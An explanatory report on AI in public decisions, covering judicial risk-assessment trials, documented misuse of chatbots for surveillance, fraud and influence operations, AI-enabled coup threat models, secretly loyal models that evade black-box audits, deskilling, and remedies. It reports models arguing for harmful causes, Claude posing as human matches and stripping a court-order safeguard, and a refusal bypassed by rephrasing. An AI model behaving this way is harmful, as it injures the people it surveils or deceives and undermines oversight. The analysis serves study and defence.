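Courts provide the best evidence on public decisions because researchers have randomised the advice that real judges received. The tools that produced this advice were much simpler than chatbots. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula called the Public Safety Assessment used a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they would miss a court date or commit a new crime. The scores came with a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail.

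Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from this trial, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

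It is harder to tell whether the assessment made the decisions better, because when the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released on a promise. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) solves part of this problem. Suppose that among 1,000 defendants whose assessments the judge saw, 100 were released on a promise and committed a crime, compared with 120 among 1,000 whose assessments the judge did not see. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups contained about the same number of people who would offend if released on a promise. The assessment must therefore have led the judge to require bail from about 20 more of these people, though nobody can tell which 20.

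With this method, the team found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They also found that following the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, partly by requiring unnecessary bail more often, and that a language model did worse too. Ignoring the advice was reasonable, since a person gains little from a less accurate adviser unless they can tell when it is right. The trial covered one county and one formula, so a better adviser might have had more effect.

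An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects on different groups. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written case and randomly varied whether the defendant was poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a poor one, although it contained the same information about both. The sentences were hypothetical, and judges may take more care with real defendants. But the experiment shows that neutral advice can produce unequal decisions if people interpret it differently depending on whom it is about.

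Judges seem to defer less than the analysts and investors in other experiments, plausibly because they decide similar cases every day and so have a view before they see the score, and because the score is only a number from one to six, with no supporting argument. A chatbot, by contrast, can draft the whole ruling. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told the Senate that staff had used ChatGPT in one case and Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the problems within weeks, because the orders were public and the losing side had a reason to read them closely.

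## What AI adds to the power of the people who direct it

AI can also do harm when it works as its owner intends. Unlike a judge who mistakenly signs an order containing invented quotations, a security service that uses AI to list dissidents gets the result it wants. In such cases the harm comes from a person's aims, as Wiener feared, and the AI supplies skill, labour and speed. It can replace staff who might have refused an order or reported it. It can also give a few people abilities that once required an organisation, and its makers can build it to serve one person covertly.

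### Fewer people who can refuse

Suppose the labour minister wanted to find the trainees who had signed opposition petitions and quietly turn them away from further courses. She would once have needed analysts to match the names, technicians to open the records and managers to pass on the order. Any of them could refuse, stall or call a journalist. If each of n people independently has a 5% chance of doing so, then

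P(nobody refuses or reports) = 0.95ⁿ

With fifty people involved, the order gets through quietly about 8% of the time. With five, it does so 77% of the time.

Human staff take cues from their colleagues, and many bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders without a leak. But fifty copies of one AI model are even less independent of each other. They will usually all comply or all decline, and if they decline, a minister directing them can reword the request and try again.

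Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes how one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali, used Claude as the main engineering workforce on a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, but the consultant had Claude remove that requirement from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. A human engineer might have done the same, but a project this large would once have employed many engineers, any of whom could have objected.

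A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

Using a company's model adds one outside observer, the company itself. Anthropic noticed both operations and banned the accounts. It shares such findings with authorities when it thinks this appropriate. But the Malian platform runs on models installed on its own premises, so the ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform.

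### Whether the AI refuses instead

A model that reliably refused harmful requests could take over the role of the reluctant employee. In August 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether models refuse when the request is for harmful persuasion. For *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade a simulated user, played by another model, on 600 topics. These ranged from harmless opinions, such as cake being better than pie, to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The test therefore measures models' propensity to attempt persuasion, and did not require attempts on real people.

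Every model argued for the harmless opinions, and many also argued for the crimes. GPT-4o refused on only 10–40% of the clearly harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to argue the case about 30% of the time on the most ethically fraught topics. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, it almost never refused.

Google began work on the problem after hearing of the results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 tried to persuade people on extreme topics at least 50 percentage points less often. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the figures are weak evidence of current refusal rates. The change in Gemini suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour once they look for it, but the retrained GPT-4o shows that someone able to retrain a model can bring it back.

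The test also made the harmful purpose plain, which real operators often avoid doing. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human matches. The instructions looked like those for ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange investigators sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness.

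Even if an AI model firmly refuses a request, the user may just get the work done elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The refusal did little to hinder the operators, since they also had Chinese models running on their own machines.

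### What small groups produced and what it achieved

Developers can see what people make with their models far better than what happens afterwards. The table shows the two separately for five influence operations. Anthropic reported the first three. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the fourth, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the last.

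| Operation | Output | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement from real audiences |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Matching videos on several channels, but no evidence of a wider audience |
| A Russian-run content desk in the Central African Republic | Daily material for an FM radio station | A real broadcast audience, but no measure of changed opinions |
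| Russian promoters of a sham think tank | Posts advertising a website of mostly copied articles | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Chinese campaigns about US data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons for fake accounts | Little or no engagement |

These small teams produced a remarkable amount of content, but the effects were mostly slight. AI had made the writing almost effortless, but the operators still needed an audience. The radio operation had the widest reach of the five because it already had a station. In another case OpenAI describes, a Russian operator generated seven posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

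Both companies rate influence operations on a scale that measures how far material spreads, so even a high rating would not show that anyone changed their mind. The companies also know only about the misuse they catch, and they sometimes catch an operation before it has had time to build an audience. OpenAI also has a stake in the last case, because the campaigns attacked its industry and a connected network of accounts attacked the company itself.

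Fraud can be profitable with only a few victims. Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so matching that volume would have taken about 350 full-time staff. The operators still paid real people to make video calls, and there was about one real profile for every three AI ones. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

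Evidence of losses is limited in other cases too. A romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia used both human workers and a chatbot. The scammers' own messages suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at once and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The best outside confirmation of harm is the FBI's public warning about another network's scam, in which members posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud.

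### Reaching one decision-maker

Somebody who wants the training programme extended could try to influence the official who decides, instead of the public. People have long targeted ministers and generals this way. Because AI makes this cheaper, it may become worthwhile to target someone much less senior.

In an operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a single operator used Claude to compile detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on prominent journalists, and on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. The operator also wrote testimony for two apparently independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview describes testimony delivered in a live session, but Anthropic says in its account of the case that it could not confirm whether the testimony or the files reached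 their intended audiences.

Impersonation exploits trust that somebody else has earned. People working for media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and copy his style. They used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know an AI was involved. An official wary of strangers might be much less careful with a message that sounds like it came from a colleague she has known for years.

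AI can also help an operator stay in contact with people for days in a language the operator doesn't speak. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units, offering some of them payment for information. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and advised on the next step. Users probably based in China also used ChatGPT to draft emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. OpenAI found no evidence of replies and could not confirm that the users had sent the emails.

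None of these cases shows that an official changed a decision. The persuasion experiments don't show whether one would, because an average shift among thousands of volunteers doesn't tell us how likely a particular person is to do a particular thing. The models in those experiments also had far less information about each person than a dossier would provide.

An operator may not need any particular person to give in, and AI makes it much less work to approach many people. If fifty officials could each leak the same file, and each independently had a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would leak it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% is invented for illustration, and the total would be lower if officials warned one another.

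### Covert loyalty to one person

A covertly loyal AI is more dangerous than one that openly follows its owner's orders, because other people rely on it without taking its loyalty into account. If a supplier's chief executive had its AI advisers trained to protect his interests, every ministry that bought them would unknowingly receive advice meant to serve him.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built test models of three sizes with a narrow secret loyalty. Auditors did better when told whom the model served, but their detection rate was still low when they could only question it. Checks of the training data reliably found the examples planted to create the loyalty. An outside auditor with access to that data may therefore be able to detect it, but an executive who can plant the examples may also control who sees the data.

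### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar brought these possibilities together in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought. Their argument has roughly four parts:

1. People who seize power have needed many others to co-operate, and those others can refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists.
3. A few people could control that AI, because it openly obeys them, because it is secretly loyal to them, or because only they have access to the most capable systems.
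4. Those few, or even one person, could then take power without wide support, including in an established democracy.

The first premise is largely true of past coups. The second needs AI far beyond today's, at least for soldiers, because machines would have to hold buildings, control crowds and keep themselves supplied. Anthropic caught Russian freelancers using Claude to develop a drone swarm designed to choose targets and detonate without human approval, which they had tested in simulation and partly loaded onto real hardware. Such a swarm could kill people but not govern a capital. Armed forces would also have to adopt autonomous weapons on a large scale before anyone could turn them against the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take control of these weapons, including political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders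 and cyberattack.

Exclusive access would also have to give its holders a much larger advantage than anyone has demonstrated. Developers keep some models from the general public, but having a better model is not enough to overpower a state. Secret loyalty is partly possible now, but a secretly loyal system would need to be far more capable than the test models to help plan a coup, behave normally for years and pass its loyalty on to the models it helped build.

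A leader who already holds office needs much less. Existing AI can help a government find its critics, rank them and decide whom to watch. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude refused to write a report for China's "stability maintenance" system, but after the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance naming ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how AI could undermine civilian control, says this kind of consolidation is probably more plausible than a coup. Consolidation also fits the documented cases much better, though most of them come from states that repressed the same groups before they had AI.

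Rival states are one possible obstacle to a takeover. They would have strong reasons to resist a group that used AI to seek power over the whole world, but the group might turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance before they could respond. They are a weaker safeguard against a takeover inside one country, since foreign governments often deal with whoever controls the capital city. Fear of a rival can also help the plotters by giving them a justification for putting all advanced AI under one command.

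Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make exclusive access harder to keep. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could use their own AI to detect a plot. But a downloaded model doesn't come with the computing power to run a million copies, or with an army's communications network. The same models let a government use AI where no developer can see it, as in Mali. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread access is automatically safe.

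It also argues that concentrated power alone does not establish lasting disempowerment without an explanation of why the available means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give part of that explanation. A court that rules against a president needs people to enforce the ruling, and they could be replaced with machines that obey the president. The replacement would have to go a long way before anyone stopped it, because legislatures control budgets, and unions, local governments and ordinary officials can all obstruct a leader who has automated only part of the state.

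The loyalty of the security forces is the strongest obstacle for now, because human soldiers can refuse orders. Whether they refuse depends partly on what they expect others to do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on research by Naunihal Singh, which found that visible signs of control and expected support influence whether units comply. A group might therefore succeed without replacing the army if it could convince each unit that the others had already joined. AI could help fake those signs, though commanders who can phone one another could expose the fakes.

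Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power. That protection weakens if every force depends on AI from the same supplier, because whoever secretly controls the supplier's model could disable them all at once.

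## How long reliance weakens skill and oversight

Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and officials can overturn bad recommendations, only if they can recognize them. People mostly learn this skill by doing the work. If an AI does the work for years, its supervisors may lose the ability to catch its mistakes, and newcomers may never gain it.

### The irony of automation

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants in which a control system ran the process and a human operator handled abnormal conditions. She pointed out that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the system improves, because the operator is left with the situations the system can't handle. The operator faces these with less practice and less knowledge of what the plant has been doing.

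Suppose the official at the labour ministry used to assess 100 programmes a year, and an AI adviser now handles 80 of them well enough that she only signs off on them. She still practises on the other 20. If a better adviser handles 95, she practises on only five, and those are the cases that were too hard for the better system.

The decline could be hard to see. The careful official's decisions were right in 82% of cases, two points better than her adviser's. If lack of practice halves the share of the adviser's wrong answers that she overturns, from 30% to 15%, her accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 79%. Few ministries would notice a three-point drop, but her review would now make the decisions slightly less accurate than the adviser's own.

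### How routine approval could shape the next model

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make the irony worse. An agent produces plans, actions and messages faster than anyone can read them, and keeps stopping to ask for permission. The user, who is also trying to get a job done, starts approving requests without looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue. She then loses situation awareness, her grasp of what the system is doing and why. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. As developers do less of the work themselves, their skill declines and the next review becomes harder.

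When developers train new models on users' approvals, weaker oversight affects those models too. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 95% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones, while a tired reviewer approves 98% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones. The careful reviewer's approval is much stronger evidence that a plan is sound. If tired reviewers approve a short, confident summary more often than a better plan, training will favour the summary, much as it can favour flattery, and the next agent's work will be easier to approve and harder to check.

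Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and nobody has measured a complete one. The step in which users' approvals feed back into training is the most speculative. Companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, so approvals from tired users may matter less than the argument implies, though human corrections would then matter less too. The claim that users lose skill is easier to test.

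### Doctors with and without the software

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can become cancerous. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, covering 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without the software, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these procedures in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after.

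That is a drop of about a fifth, but the doctors may not have got worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

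*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
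| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But that recovery would not help an official who uses an AI adviser every day and has to notice when it is wrong.

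The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

### Skills that people never acquire

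Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence that AI can interfere with learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

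That gap is probably an overestimate, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped weaker participants stay in. A second experiment tested everyone beforehand and found a smaller gap, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%. Most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores may partly reflect differences between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. Participants also earned nothing extra for right answers, so some may have lost interest when the AI was taken away.

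A study of people working on fractions for a few minutes can't show lasting harm, but studies of schools and colleges cover longer periods. In an experiment with about 1,000 students, Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice. It improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. A tutor designed to support learning largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

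*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from an online maths platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving objects on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% on the same comparison, which would lower a student's chance of being right from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were using AI there.

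The researchers could not tell who used a chatbot, and the 25% figure comes from only 6,698 answers, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. But a change in the curriculum or the students would not easily explain why supervised results got worse while unsupervised results improved.

Most of this research shows people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one, which may be the bigger problem for oversight. Today's senior analysts learned by cleaning data and writing first drafts, which an agent can now do for their juniors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. A ministry could miss a similar loss of learning among its staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that it is much easier to see from data on AI use how people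 apply the skills they have than whether newcomers are acquiring them. It also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

Few studies have tracked how people's checking skills change over time. In a several-week study by Rani and colleagues, AI helped people judge claims more accurately while they used it. Over the weeks, their accuracy before getting help did not improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline.

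### Surrender, self-reports and brain activity

Some findings cited as evidence of deskilling do not measure skill over time. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the first of its three experiments, 359 people answered puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to be right or wrong at random.

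People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about four-fifths of the time. In a later experiment, immediate feedback and payment for correct answers did not eliminate the pattern. These results show deference within a single task, and the study did not test whether participants reasoned worse afterwards. But they suggest how skill might fade, since someone who adopts an answer gets no practice at working it out.

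Professionals who used an AI planning tool said in interviews for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) that they had become worse at planning by hand and checking quality. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and treats changes in their confidence as a sign of eroding skill, but confidence is a poor guide to ability. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by almost 12 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

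Brain measurements are even weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples. Lower connectivity also doesn't show that the writers can no longer write alone, since a brain would probably do less during a task that software is mostly doing.

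### Conversations in which users handed over their judgement

People can also give up their own judgement without losing any skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three harms of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An official, for example, might come to believe something false about her programme, adopt the AI's view of what matters in place of her own, or send a letter it drafted that doesn't express what she thinks.

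A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation was rated severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard counts "severe" as a match for "moderate", so the rates are approximate.

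Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two harms was rarer. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

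Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that conflicted with their values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not return to the chat to say so.

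In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. A company that monitors ratings might therefore learn when users regret sending a message but miss the false beliefs they still hold.

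Potential for harm also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the model, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. They examined each conversation separately, so they also could not tell whether anyone's judgement weakened over months of use.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

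People have given up many skills to tools without obvious harm. For example, Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered because they rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that meta-analyses of earlier technologies provide evidence against the fear of deskilling, and that people working with AI are often more capable than before.

People can also learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 37% described doing work they previously couldn't do. These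 are also self-reports and warrant the same caution as the complaints.

Losing a skill is most dangerous when people need that skill to notice that the tool has failed. The comparison with GPS works best where a failure is easy to see, as when a driver can see that the GPS has led them to a river. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting search engines, which return results for the user to evaluate, with agents, which take actions that the user has to authorise.

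By that test, the official can safely forget how to calculate a regression by hand. She still needs to know enough about training programmes to find a six-point rise in employment surprising, and to follow the adviser's work closely enough to ask why it left out the scanned follow-up study. She also needs to recognise when she doesn't know something. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with AI advice rarely admitted that they didn't know. It is still untested whether advice that is usually correct has the same effect.

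A second AI could help her find a missing study or an implausible number, but if the two systems disagreed, she would need her own knowledge to choose between them. No tool can determine whether the ministry should care more about how many trainees find work or about which ones do, because that depends on what the ministry is for. She can ask an AI adviser to set out the arguments, but she must be able to recognise when its answer has already settled the question for her.

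## What reduces these risks

An official who wants to keep her own judgement can start by forming a view before she reads the AI's answer. Researchers have tested this and several other remedies, mostly in short online experiments. A remedy that works against one mechanism often does nothing against another. For example, thinking harder may stop the official from deferring to the AI, but it won't reveal an instruction in the AI's system prompt.

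### Slowing people down

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people pause before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. With an AI adviser, a person might write down an answer before seeing the AI's, or explain why the AI's suggestion could be wrong. Such explanations have significantly reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

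*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) reviews research in which forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in single decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

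Before she opens the chatbot's draft, the official could write down whether she thinks dropouts should count. If she later changed her mind, she could see that from her note, whereas she might otherwise forget. The note wouldn't stop her from changing her mind, and many analysts in the Greenfields trial did so when the agent contradicted them. She can only do this for choices she knows about, so it would help if the chatbot first listed its assumptions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which people were better at checking and steering a data analysis when the AI split it into assumptions and subgoals that they could edit.

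In another proposal, evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. This suits the problem seen in the Greenfields trial well, because the agent there rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. Researchers could test the proposal by repeating the trial with an agent that has to argue both sides. But the system would still choose which options to list, and could argue more persuasively for one than for another.

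Forcing functions also take time. A two-minute pause for each of the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war would have taken a single team 33 hours. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) suggests saving the interruptions for subjects the user knows less well. In its pilot, models told that the user was a language-technology specialist intervened on 3% of computing questions and on all the medical and legal ones. The pilot did not test whether this improved decisions.

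### Warnings during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings on 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the chatbot tried to influence them, for example by flattering them or praising a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its neighbour. Some participants read a briefing on such tactics beforehand. Others saw a cartoon dog that barked when a separate AI model detected a tactic.

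| Help given | Steered suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning people could dismiss did significantly better than no help. Of that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help. The researchers had expected requiring a written reply to work best. With 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to show that the reply weakened the warning, but its results don't support requiring one.

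The warnings changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulative tactics. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. Participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4% of those messages. The measure covers only steered suggestions, so the warnings may also have put people off good ones.

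### Evidence and silence

Evidence gives people something to check the AI's answer against, which an explanation alone may not. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

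Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. About 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with one, so the explanations partly replaced reading. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people opened it only 10–28% of the time. A ministry could therefore ask for the relevant table to appear next to each claim, instead of a footnote.

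Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment does not measure how much the evidence helped. Participants also lost nothing by choosing more research, whereas an official with a deadline would lose time. Participants were told that the documents were reasonably reliable, and some treated statistics as a sign of a credible source, although anyone who plants a misleading web page can include statistics.

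An AI adviser can also stay silent when it has little to add. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people, who each made eight financial decisions. One group's AI always gave advice. The other group's AI withheld advice twice, and the researchers had told people that it would speak when its input was judged beneficial. Both groups received correct advice on the last two decisions.

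Among the quarter of participants who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance of that advice rose from 38% with the constant adviser to 53% with the selective one. Among the rest, it fell from 73% to 68%, a drop that could be due to chance. Confident people often reject good advice, so an adviser that speaks selectively could help them. However, the constant adviser had used two of its turns to recommend a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well. These needless contradictions may have irritated the confident participants, in which case the comparison overstates the benefit of silence.

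The experiment doesn't show that an AI which abstains when unsure prevents overreliance, because all the advice was correct and the silences were random. Silence could even help an adviser with a hidden objective, since people might believe it more readily on the question that mattered if it had said nothing on minor ones.

### Finding hidden objectives and learned habits

Disclosure did little to protect people in the experiments on sponsored products and savings plans. Noticing the influence may not protect them either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one shopping study in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed the AI steering them, and another in which people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

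Disclosure may be more useful to outsiders, such as journalists or a ministry's purchasing department, who can compare an adviser's instructions with its answers. After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI began publishing the chatbot's system prompts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to be transparent about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including those made through system messages. It encourages, but does not require, businesses that build on the models to follow the same principles. A ministry that buys its chatbot from such a business would need a contract that gives it access to the prompt, and would still have to trust that the supplier had shown it the prompt in use.

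Outsiders can test an AI adviser for bias without seeing its prompt. They can run the same task many times, change the order of the options and count which ones the adviser picks. To check whether it favours a sponsor, they can randomly swap the brand names on two products and see whether the recommendation follows the product or the name. If the brand name had no effect, the recommendation would follow the same name in all 20 independent trials only about once in 500,000 such sets of trials. These tests are cheap because they need no human participants, but they can miss a bias that appears only with certain users or topics. They also don't measure how far people would follow the biased advice.

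Software can also search conversations for manipulation. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models judge conversations between AI assistants and simulated users. When the models answered yes or no, they almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the manipulative ones. When the models instead scored manipulation from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated even low scores as suspicious, they missed 20%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on those conversations. Assistants that planned their approach received lower manipulation scores and persuaded more of the simulated users, so detectors may be worst at catching the most effective manipulators.

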